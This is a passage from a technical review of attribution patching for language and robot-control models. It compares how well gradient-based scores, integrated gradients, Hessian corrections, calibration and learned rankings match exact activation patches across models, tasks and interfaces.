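| Exact | 0.98 | 0.40 |

The second-order estimate closes less than half of the gap in the saturated case and is worse than the plain score in the mild case. The softmax curves upwards where its output is 0.3 but downwards where its output is above 0.5, so the curvature at the start predicts the second half of the change poorly.

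Higher-order terms don't solve the problem. Adding the third-order term raises the estimate in the saturated case to 1.71, and adding the fourth raises it to 4.25. The change in the attention score is too large for the Taylor series to converge.

Zhang and Wang found a similar failure in Pythia-410M on the name task. For the five heads with the largest exact effects, the average error was 22% of the range of exact effects with the plain score and 47% after the correction.

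Their remedy, *multi-step HVP*, divides the patch into $K$ equal parts and recalculates the derivatives at the start of each:

1. Set the activation to $a_k = a_b + \frac{k}{K}\delta$, starting with $k=0$, and run the rest of the model.
2. Compute the gradient and the curvature along $\delta$ at that point.
3. Add the linear and quadratic terms for a step of length $\delta/K$, then continue with the next $k$.

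The total is

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\right].$$

Each step's remainder shrinks as $1/K^3$ and there are $K$ steps, so the bound on the total shrinks as $1/K^2$. Using five steps cuts the bound 25-fold. On the Pythia-410M task, five steps brought the error down to 18%.

### Integrating over one activation

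*Integrated gradients* (IG) uses only first derivatives, but averages them along the way from the base value to the source value:

$$\int_0^1 \nabla M(a_b + t\,\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt = M(a_s) - M(a_b).$$

The two sides are equal by the fundamental theorem of calculus. IG therefore converges to the exact effect of patching an activation if only that activation moves while the rest of the base run responds normally. In practice, researchers average the gradient at a limited number of points, and five are enough for the saturated attention weight.

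This makes some of Zhang and Wang's results hard to interpret. They treat IG over one head as the upper limit on accuracy, yet its error on the Pythia-410M name task was 18% with 35 points. On factual recall, its error was 32% to 64% across three models with ten points. IG and five-step HVP agree to within one percentage point on these tasks, which suggests that both have nearly converged, but to something other than the exact effect used for comparison. This may be because the IG runs are described as holding "all other activations" at their base values. If that includes later activations, IG converges to the direct effect of a patch rather than its total effect.

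Neither IG nor the HVP method is a practical way to estimate one component's effect, because an exact patch takes only one forward pass. Each IG point takes a forward and a backward pass, equivalent to about three forward passes. Ten IG points therefore take the equivalent of about 30 forward passes, and five HVP steps take about 25.

Zhang and Wang estimate that ten-point IG would take about 25 GPU-days per task for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. By the same calculation, patching every head exactly would take less than one GPU-day.

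The one-step correction has an advantage only if a single Hessian product covers all components. Zhang and Wang describe doing this by shifting every component at once and reading off each one's part of the result, and report about 2.8 times the running time of plain attribution patching. But the part belonging to component $i$ is then

$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top (H\delta)_i = \tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

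Only the first term corrects the effect of patching $i$ alone. The sum describes interactions with components the patch leaves unchanged. For the AND gate $AB$ with both inputs at 0 on the base run, patching $A$ alone has no effect, so the plain score of 0 is correct, but the shared product adds ½.

Zhang and colleagues describe a way to remove the interactions. They multiply each component's shift by a random sign and average over several draws, so that the interaction terms tend to cancel. With few draws, the result is noisy when components interact strongly.

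### Integrating over the inputs

EAP-IG, which builds circuits from edges, avoids a separate calculation for each component. In its common form, it moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other in small steps, runs the whole model at each point, and records the gradient at every interface. It then multiplies each interface's average gradient by the full difference in the corresponding activation. Using ten points takes ten forward and ten backward passes, however many components the model has. Running ten-point IG separately on each head's activation in Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 forward and 10,240 backward passes.

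The saving comes from changing the experiment. While one activation moves, all the others move too, so the gradient reflects a mixture of the two prompts. The AND and OR gates from the start show the consequences for input $A$:

| Gate and direction | Exact effect of patching $A$ | IG over $A$ alone | IG over the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, denoising | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| AND, noising | −1 | −1 | −½ |
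| OR, denoising | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| OR, noising | 0 | 0 | −½ |

Input-level IG divides the joint effect equally between $A$ and $B$. It doesn't distinguish an AND gate from an OR gate, but it never misses either input. This can help when building a circuit, which needs both inputs of an AND gate even if patching one alone does nothing. Input-level IG also avoids EAP's failure with KL divergence, because the gradient is zero at the unpatched run but not at the points in between.

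Taking more steps doesn't make this score converge to the effect of a single patch, even without interactions. Suppose an input $x$ rises from 0 to 1, a component computes $h=x^2$, and the metric is $h^2$. Patching $h$ has an effect of 1. The gradient with respect to $h$ is $2x^2$, which averages ⅔ as $x$ rises, so the score is ⅔. The equality above requires the activation to change at a constant rate, but $h$ changes slowly at first and faster later.

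### Gradients at the midpoint

A single gradient gives a more accurate estimate when it is taken halfway between the base and source values. The metric's curvature at that midpoint contributes the same second-order term to both $M(a_s)$ and $M(a_b)$, so the term cancels in their difference. The remaining error is third-order, as with the HVP correction.

*Whose Effect Is It?* derives a relation between this error and that of ordinary attribution patching, for test sets that contain every prompt pair in both directions. Reversing a pair takes the gradient at the other end of the patch, so the average over both directions uses the gradients at the two ends. Let $c$ be the metric's third derivative along the patch, taking the whole patch as one unit of length. To leading order, the errors, as estimate minus exact effect, are

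$$\text{average of both ends: } \frac{c}{12}, \qquad \text{midpoint: } -\frac{c}{24}.$$

The midpoint gradient therefore halves the error and reverses its sign. The study checked this in 13 models at the last state before the output. The two errors had opposite signs in 880 of the 882 cases where both were nonzero, and their median ratio was −0.52.

When the attention weight rises from 0.3 to 0.7, averaging the gradients at the two ends gives an estimate of the change that is 0.044 too low, and using the gradient at the midpoint gives one that is 0.024 too high. A weighted average that gives the midpoint estimate twice the weight of the other cancels the leading errors and gives 0.401, close to the exact 0.4. This relation between the errors holds for moderate changes but not in the saturated case, where the errors are −0.89 and +1.32. There the midpoint estimate is the worse of the two,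 and the weighted average gives 1.56 instead of 0.98.

Averaging the two directions needs only one extra backward pass, so it is an easy improvement where it applies. However, the cancellation requires everything after the interface to compute the same function in both runs. This is true for the last state at the answer position and for all positions of a layer together, but not for a single head, because the reverse gradient comes from a run in which the other heads have different values. For an input to the AND gate, averaging the scores from the two directions gives ½, which matches neither denoising nor noising.

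### Calibration from a few exact patches

Zhang and colleagues measure some of the errors and use them to estimate the rest. In their GPT-2 example, four components account for 80% of the error, and a component's error on one set of prompts closely predicts its error on another. Their method, GUIDED-AP, uses regularities like these.

On a single prompt, it looks for an error that many components share:

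1. Rank the components by the absolute value of their scores, divide them into eight equal groups, and exactly patch a few from each.
2. Take the median of the errors found and add it to the score of every unpatched component.
3. Spend the remaining budget on exact patches of the components with the largest scores.

Using the median keeps a few extreme errors from distorting the correction. If five components have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, their total absolute error is 0.58. Subtracting the median, 0.02, from each error lowers the total to 0.50, while subtracting the mean, 0.116, raises it to 0.77.

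Zhang and colleagues tested this on MLP neurons with 256 exact patches per layer. In Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they spent the same running time patching only the neurons with the largest scores. The sample has to be representative, since the error rose in eight of nine settings when they calculated the shift from those largest-scoring neurons instead.

A common shift makes the estimated effect sizes more accurate, but it doesn't identify neurons that the scores missed. On Gemma-2-9B, both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the shift adds little for a researcher who only wants a shortlist of the largest effects.

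GUIDED-AP uses exact patches on earlier prompts to learn a separate correction for each component, then applies it to the component's average score across many new prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without any exact patches on the new prompts. In the settings where correction helped, it took an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the earlier patches had used.

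On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure made the averages 52% worse. The calibration patches were concentrated on prompts where a component had a large score, and the error on those prompts may differ from the component's average error. Choosing calibration prompts at random for each component would avoid this bias but use more patches on components that hardly matter.

### Bounding what the ranking missed

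Corrections improve estimates but can't guarantee that a shortlist is complete. Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check to AtP\*. They repeatedly patch random sets of components, including each component with probability $p$. For component $n$, they then calculate

$$\hat I(n) = \text{mean effect of sets with } n \;-\; \text{mean effect of sets without } n.$$

If the components' effects roughly add up, the contributions of the others average out when we estimate the effect of one. Every forward pass then provides information about every component, though any one component's effect can be hard to distinguish from the rest.

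To bound the misses, they find the smallest effect size that they can rule out from the data for every component outside the shortlist, at a chosen confidence level. In one example, with a shortlist of 1,024 and a single prompt pair, they identified the size of the largest real miss from the bound fairly early in sampling. In another, over many prompts and with no large miss, the bound kept tightening as they added samples. Sampling over many prompts also took far less compute than exactly patching all 1,024 shortlisted components on every pair.

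The guarantee depends on additivity, which compensating components violate. Suppose two heads can each supply the answer alone, so that patching either has no effect and patching both lowers the metric by 1. A set that contains one head also contains the other with probability $p$, so the method estimates an effect of $-p$ for each. When the sets are small, $p$ is small and both heads look unimportant. That is correct for single patches, but a researcher still can't safely leave both heads out of a circuit.

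### Learning the ranking directly

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give up on estimating separate effects and train a ranking for the task of building circuits. This is MAttr, the method whose circuits overshot the full model in the comparison with JuntaLearner. Every component has a trainable score $s_i$, initially 0. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a circuit size $k$ at random.
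2. Give each component a weight $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$ between 0 and 1, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the constant $c_k$ makes the weights sum to $k$.
3. Run the model with each component's output set to $\alpha_i$ times its own value plus $1-\alpha_i$ times its source value.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model keeps its original answer.

Because $k$ keeps changing, one set of scores has to work for circuits of all sizes. After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are a weighted form of integrated gradients with their average subtracted. Further training adjusts the scores for how components work together.

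On MIB's leaderboard, the edge version of MAttr had an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. A perfect match has a CPR of 1, so this score mostly reflects overshooting. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add a measure based on how often small circuits give the right answer. Adding the same number to every MAttr score also leaves all the weights unchanged, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and a single score doesn't measure the size of an effect.

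### Accurate scores and faithful circuits

GIM, which alters the gradients of the softmax, the norm and products of activations, does well in tests of circuit faithfulness but poorly when Zhang and Wang judge it head by head. Its error on the five most important heads was significantly higher than that of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the name task in GPT-2, the error was 55% with GIM and 18% with attribution patching. GIM also usually found fewer of the most important heads, so the problem isn't only one of scale. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 24% of the true top five, compared with 46% for attribution patching.

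In a smaller test on Pythia-410M, however, GIM reduced the median error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. Most heads have small effects, so both results could hold if GIM improves typical scores but distorts the largest ones. Zhang and Wang don't test this explanation.

Some loss of accuracy is expected because GIM is designed to estimate the joint effect of several attention scores, and so overstates the effect of each one alone. But choosing a good circuit may depend on these joint effects. Suppose removing head A or head B alone lowers the metric by 0.01, removing both lowers it by 0.99, and removing an independent head C lowers it by 0.05. The exact individual effects rank C first, but a circuit that keeps only C loses 0.99, while one that keeps only A loses 0.06. A method that overstates the separate effects of A and B can therefore choose the better circuit.

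Accuracy and faithfulness can still improve together. Zhang and Wang built circuits from five-step HVP scores for individual edges. These circuits beat both EAP and EAP-IG on CPR and on CMD in five of the six MIB model-task combinations tested. GIM wasn't in that test, so the experiments don't directly show how much faithfulness it gains in exchange for less accurate head scores. On the same benchmark, Arora and colleagues found that MAttr outperformed rankings from exact patches of single components. Those rankings have no approximation error, but they don't capture which components depend on one another.

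## How reliability varies across architectures and tasks

Attribution scores track exact effects closely in some models and hardly at all in others. The evidence is hard to combine because studies use different prompts, interfaces and measures of agreement.

### Agreement in one table

*Pearson correlation*, $r$, is 1 when scores rise in a straight line with exact effects and 0 when there is no linear relation. It ignores scale, so scores that are all a tenth of the right size still have $r=1$. A single large effect can dominate $r$. If five components have exact effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 and scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, $r$ is −0.45 even though four of the scores are exactly right.

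Rank correlations depend only on the order of the components. Spearman's $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that the scores order correctly minus the share they order incorrectly. Relative error measures how large the scores' errors are.

The table covers uncorrected scores. It also includes a result from *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026), which compared the effect of removing a component with the size of a gradient rather than with an attribution score. Ye presents this comparison as a test of gradient-based attribution.

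| Source | Model | Task | Interface | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Eight language models | Name task | State | Pearson $r$ | 0.23 to 0.75 |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Same eight | Name task | Attention output | Pearson $r$ | 0.40 to 0.98 |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Same eight | Name task | MLP output | Pearson $r$ | 0.01 to 0.91 |
| Zhang and Wang | Five language models | Name task | Head output | Error on top five heads | 15% to 22% |
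| Zhang and Wang | Four language models | Greater-Than | Head output | Error on top five heads | 7% to 44% |
| Zhang and Wang | Five language models | Factual recall | Head output | Error on top five heads | 42% to 69% |
| Zhang and Wang | Four language models | All three tasks | Head output | Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.35 to 0.72 |
| Zhang and Wang | GPT-2 small | Name task | One learned feature of a state | Pearson $r$ | Above 0.999 |
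| *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* | GR00T N1.7 | Robot control | Attention output | Pearson $r$ | 0.946 |
| *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* | π0.5 | Robot control | Attention output | Pearson $r$ | 0.089 |
| Ye | Small transformers | Reversing a list | Weights (gradient size only) | Spearman's $\rho$ | 0.72 |
| Ye | Small transformers | Sorting a list | Weights (gradient size only) | Spearman's $\rho$ | 0.27 |

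Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same kind of prompts and the same metric throughout, so their correlations can be compared across interfaces and models. The two robot-control models also share a task and a set of corruptions. The errors Zhang and Wang report are all for head outputs, but they corrupted the prompts differently for the name task than for the other tasks, so some of the difference between tasks may come from the corruption. An error percentage can't be converted into a correlation, and Ye's figures don't measure the accuracy of attribution scores.

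### Eight models on the name task

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built 100 prompt pairs by swapping the two names in each sentence. They scored every state, attention output and MLP output, and compared the scores with exact patches. Each cell gives the correlation for plain attribution patching, then for relevance patching (RelP).

| Model | State | Attention output | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
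| GPT-2 small | 0.75; 0.97 | 0.98; 0.96 | 0.20; 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67; 0.88 | 0.96; 0.98 | 0.55; 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74; 0.85 | 0.46; 0.97 | 0.01; 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73; 0.90 | 0.98; 0.99 | 0.51; 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70; 0.87 | 0.88; 0.90 | 0.50; 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68; 0.92 | 0.93; 0.97 | 0.72; 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23; 0.55 | 0.40; 0.57 | 0.47; 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39; 0.77 | 0.94; 0.96 | 0.91; 0.95 |

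The interface with the best plain scores varies by model. Attention outputs have the highest correlation in six of the eight models, but states do better in GPT-2 large and MLP outputs do better in Qwen2-7B. In GPT-2 small, scores for states are much more reliable than scores for MLP outputs, while in Gemma2-2B the order is reversed. Researchers therefore can't use results on GPT-2 small to choose an interface for a new model.

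Larger models tend to have lower correlations, though not always. In the Pythia and Qwen2 families, the larger model has a lower plain correlation at all three interfaces. In the GPT-2 family, the correlation for attention outputs falls sharply in the large model, but the correlation for states hardly changes.

One badly estimated component with a large effect can sharply lower a Pearson correlation, so the low correlations for MLP outputs don't mean that most MLP scores are wrong. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found a poor match only for the first MLP. RelP's heatmaps for GPT-2 small and large also show a clear mismatch at the first MLP.

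RelP has the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gain is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, from 0.006 to 0.956. These experiments used RelP's rules for normalisation and activation functions, plus a rule for gated MLPs in Qwen2 and Gemma. They didn't use its rule that holds attention weights constant, so the improvement in GPT-2 and Pythia must come from the treatment of normalisation and activation functions. The study doesn't test these two separately.

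The rule for activation functions writes the GELU as $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant. For the neuron whose input rises from −1 to 2, this makes the coefficient 0.159 instead of the true slope of −0.083. The estimate changes from −0.25 to 0.48, which has the right sign but is far below the exact effect of 2.11. In Qwen2-7B, RelP's correlations are only 0.55 to 0.62, so its rules leave much of the error in that model.

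Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits of learned features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits were about as faithful as those found using integrated gradients with ten steps, which takes several times as much computation. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's behaviour, while roughly 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The experiment evaluated whole circuits, so it doesn't show how accurate the individual scores are.

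Zhang and Wang measured the accuracy of plain scores for individual features. In GPT-2 small's name task, they tested about 2,500 features of the state at each of layers 5 and 9. The scores' correlations with exact effects were 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9, far above the 0.75 that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found for whole states in the same model. The two studies used different prompts and metrics, and a few large features could dominate the correlations. Still, the gap fits the earlier argument that a linear estimate works well for a change that is small relative to the stream. It also shows that inaccurate scores for whole states don't imply inaccurate scores for parts of them.

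### Errors by model and task

Zhang and Wang's main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of exact effects. If the exact effects run from −0.2 to 0.8 and the five scores are off by 0.2 on average, the error is 20%.

| Model | Name task | Greater-Than | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18% | 44% | |
| Pythia-410M | 22% | 36% | 69% |
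| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 7% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | | | 61% |

In all four models with results for both the name task and factual recall, the error is about three times as high on factual recall. The error differs much less between models within either task.

Part of this difference may come from how effects are spread across heads. A method that gives every head a score of 0 is useless, but its error would be only 28% if one head had an effect of 1, the next four had effects of 0.1 and the rest had none. Its error would be 100% if all five top heads had an effect of 1. An error of 50% could therefore be better or worse than no information, depending on the task.

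The corruption also differs by task. Zhang and Wang swapped the names for the name task, but for factual recall and Greater-Than they replaced the token at position 3 with a random vocabulary token. In their example prompt, "The war lasted from the year 17XX to the year 17", that token is "from", or "lasted" if the count includes a start marker, so replacing it leaves the year intact. If they applied the rule as described, the Greater-Than errors concern the model's response to a garbled phrase rather than to a different year.

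The lowest error, 7% for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, calls for particular caution. The task requires a two-digit number to be a single token, but Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers. Zhang and Wang leave several correction methods out of this comparison for that reason, and the same problem could affect the plain score. The next-lowest error is 15%, for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the name task.

A separate test shows how much the source activations matter. Here Zhang and Wang report the median error over all heads, which is usually lower than the error on the top five:

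| Model and task | Source from another prompt | Source set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, name task | 4.9% | 13.2% |
| Pythia-410M, name task | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 17.0% | 19.2% |

Replacing activations with zeros makes the estimate much worse in GPT-2 but somewhat better in Pythia-410M. In Gemma-2-2B, the error was 7.4% with a random-token corruption and 16.1% with activations from another prompt. An error measured with one kind of replacement therefore may not hold for another, even in the same model at the same interface.

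The size of the error is also a poor predictor of ranking quality. Gemma-2-2B has an error of 52% on factual recall, yet its $\tau$ of 0.72 is the highest that Zhang and Wang report. Ignoring ties, this means the scores order 86% of head pairs correctly. GPT-2 small has an error of only 18% on the name task but a lower $\tau$ of 0.57.

These values of $\tau$ are based on ranking heads by their average absolute scores over many prompts. The order of the two settings reverses on individual prompts, where plain scores found 47% of the true top five heads for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall and 88% for GPT-2 small on the name task. Plain scores can therefore rank heads well on average but still miss many of the top heads on individual prompts.

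### Two robot-control models

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compares scores with exact effects in two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The study drew 10,000 time steps at random from the about 101,000 in LIBERO-10, a set of 378 recorded episodes covering ten tasks. It corrupted only the instruction, by substituting synonyms or broader terms, reversing directions such as "left", naming objects that weren't in the scene, or deleting the text.

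Both models produce movements by gradually turning noise into a sequence of actions. At each step they predict a velocity, the direction in which to change the noisy actions. The metric is the squared difference between the predicted velocity and the target from the recorded demonstration. The patches replace activations at the attention output of selected layers in the part of the model that generates actions.

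In GR00T N1.7, the scores match the exact effects closely, with a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a Spearman correlation of 0.972. In π0.5, the correlations are 0.089 and 0.097, and neither differs significantly from zero. The p-values imply that the π0.5 correlations rest on only about 60 points, so each point is probably an average for one layer and corruption rather than a single time step. Even so, the difference between the models is too large to dismiss as noise.

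The most serious attribution errors in π0.5 occur when the instruction's directions are reversed. At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the scores are slightly positive, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects are negative, between −0.05 and −0.35. Restoring the original activation at these layers therefore reduces the model's error, but the scores predict a tiny increase. Leaving out this corruption raises the Spearman correlation to 0.251, which is still not significant, and barely changes the Pearson correlation.

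Squaring the velocity error makes the metric nonlinear, but this can't explain the reversed sign. Let $e$ be the error in the predicted velocity on the base run and $d$ the change caused by the patch. The squared error changes by

$$|e+d|^2-|e|^2 = 2\,e\cdot d+|d|^2.$$

If the rest of the model were linear, the score would be $2\,e\cdot d$, and the exact effect would always be at least as large. In these four layers the exact effect is smaller, so the cause must be a nonlinearity inside the model, provided that the score and the exact patch replace the same tensor. The paper's description of the site leaves some doubt about whether they do.

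The two models also use language differently. In π0.5, the action-generating part shares attention layers with the model that processes images and text, while GR00T N1.7 brings that information in through separate cross-attention layers. The study treats any link between this difference and its results as a hypothesis, because the models differ in other ways. It also suggests that nonlinearities accumulate over many layers, but depth alone can't explain the failure, since GR00T's action module has 32 layers and its scores are accurate.

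### State-space models and multiple streams

All the models in the table use attention. None of the comparisons includes a state-space model such as Mamba, which carries information between tokens through a recurrent state. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite an earlier version of relevance propagation for Mamba, but they tested RelP only on transformers. This evidence therefore doesn't establish how accurate attribution scores are in state-space models.

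The equations do suggest where errors would arise. In a simplified Mamba layer with input $x_t$ at token $t$, the recurrent state $h_t$ and output $y_t$ are

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t,$$

where the model computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from $x_t$. If a researcher replaces $h_t$ and leaves the layer's inputs alone, the layer's outputs change linearly, so any error comes from later computation. Replacing $x_t$ also changes the three matrices, which adds nonlinearity within the layer. The two patches ask different questions, because $h_t$ contains information from all earlier tokens while $x_t$ belongs to one.

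Other models keep attention but replace the single residual stream with several. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter language model with four streams connected by learned mixing weights. With one row of $X_\ell$ for each stream, layer $\ell$ computes

$$X_{\ell+1}=H_{\mathrm{res}}X_\ell+H_{\mathrm{post}}^\top\,F(H_{\mathrm{pre}}X_\ell).$$

$H_{\mathrm{pre}}$ combines the streams into one input vector for the layer function $F$. $H_{\mathrm{post}}$ distributes the function's output among the streams, and $H_{\mathrm{res}}$ mixes the streams.

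"The residual stream at layer 10" could now mean one stream or all four, and patching one leaves the information in the others in place. A layer still has a single read and a single write, but a write no longer reaches later reads unchanged. If the mixing weights stay fixed, component $i$'s write reaches component $j$'s read multiplied by a number $c_{ij}$, which combines all the mixing along the way. The edge score becomes

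$$e_{ij}=c_{ij}\,g_j\cdot\delta w_i.$$

With this factor, edge scores still add up to write and read scores. But the model computes its mixing weights from its activations, so a patch can also change $c_{ij}$. As with normalisation and attention patterns, a researcher has to choose whether to include that change or freeze the weights.

Peng and colleagues used real interventions instead of gradients. In one experiment, they replaced one stream at one layer with its value from another prompt. The output was more sensitive to streams 0 and 2 than to streams 1 and 3. They measured the change with KL divergence because only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed the knowledge check, too few for a test based on correct answers. Attribution patching would fail with KL divergence, as EAP does.

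In another experiment, Peng and colleagues froze the mixing weights, set streams 0 and 2 to zero, and then restored one of them. Restoring stream 0 removed 81% of the damage, and restoring stream 2 removed 75%. They interpret this as redundancy, but streams that don't compensate for each other could produce similar figures. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the output. If two streams push the output equally in the same direction, losing one causes only a quarter of the damage of losing both, so restoring either removes 75%. The changes here may be too large for this approximation, but the recovery figures alone don't establish redundancy.

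The asymmetry between streams 1 and 3 is clearer. Restoring stream 3 removed 82% of the damage from losing both, while restoring stream 1 removed 67%. The two streams therefore differ in importance when the mixing weights are frozen, but this comparison doesn't measure how well a gradient would have predicted the difference.

### Gradient size without the activation difference

Ye trained transformers with four layers of four heads to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven. For each head and MLP, Ye calculated the size of the loss gradient with respect to some of its weights. To measure causal effect, Ye replaced the component's output with its average and recorded the fall in accuracy.

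The two rankings agreed fairly well on reversal (average $\rho$ = 0.72) but poorly on sorting (0.27). Setting outputs to zero instead of their average gave similar results (0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting). The gradient tended to rank heads in layer 1 too high and heads in layer 3, the last layer, too low.

This doesn't test attribution patching because the gradient measure leaves out the change in activation. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into an output $Wx$, and the loss has gradient $g$ at that output. For one token, the size of the weight gradient is

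$$\|g\,x^\top\| = |g|\,|x|,$$

while the attribution score for replacing the output is $g\cdot\delta$. The weight gradient depends on the length of the input, not on how far the output would move. It also ignores direction, so it can be large when the replacement has no first-order effect.

For example, take two components with inputs of the same length. One has a gradient of 10 but its output changes by 0.01, so its attribution score is 0.1. The other has a gradient of 1 and its output changes by 2, so its score is 2. Ranking by gradient size puts the first component higher, although replacing the second has 20 times the estimated effect.

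Ye attributes the failure on sorting to redundancy. Removing one overrated component lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of a model's overrated components together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual removals, but that figure compares removing all the components with removing just one. If a model has two such components, the expected drop is 6.2 points, so the actual drop is about seven times that, and the ratio is smaller with more components.

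The joint results also make the gradient ranking look less misleading. On sorting, removing the two most overrated components lowered performance by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 for the two most underrated ones. The results varied widely between models, but a large gradient sometimes indicated components that mattered together, which removing components one at a time had not revealed.

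### Stability across prompts, settings and seeds

Scores can also change when a researcher repeats an analysis on a retrained model. In Ye's sorting experiment, the correlation between gradient size and ablation effect ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across ten models that differed only in their training seed. On the reversal task, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.82. Researchers who each test one small model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same method.

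Ye also reports that head 3 of layer 3 was underrated in seven of the ten sorting models. Heads in the same layer start out interchangeable, so there is little reason to expect the same head number to have the same role in separately trained models. The pattern across layers is better evidence of stability. Layer 1 contained 21 of the 35 overrated heads, and layer 3 contained 17 of the 31 underrated heads.

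Methods that build circuits are also sensitive to prompts and settings. Zhang and Wang cite a variance analysis by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2026), which shows that EAP-IG is unstable when either changes. Averaging over more prompts reduces random variation, but it can't remove the effect of a corruption that every prompt pair shares.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to avoid this dependence by ranking components without corrupted prompts. Their method works with gradients of the loss with respect to the weights:

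1. Write several paraphrases of each example and average their gradients, so that differences in wording tend to cancel.
2. For each layer's attention weights, and separately for its MLP weights, find the few directions that contain 95% of the squared gradient across examples.
3. Score each head or MLP matrix by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights, and multiply by a measure of how consistently the layer's gradients point the same way.

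*Beyond Patching* reports circuits comparable to or better than those from EAP and its variants on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit. However, testing these circuits still involves replacing their components with activations from corrupted prompts, so the measured performance can depend on the corruption even though the ranking doesn't. The scores also don't include an activation difference, so they don't estimate the effect of any particular patch.

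A ranking that stays the same across prompts can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that a component's attribution error tends to recur across prompts for the same task, so repeating the analysis can reproduce a mistake that an exact patch would expose.
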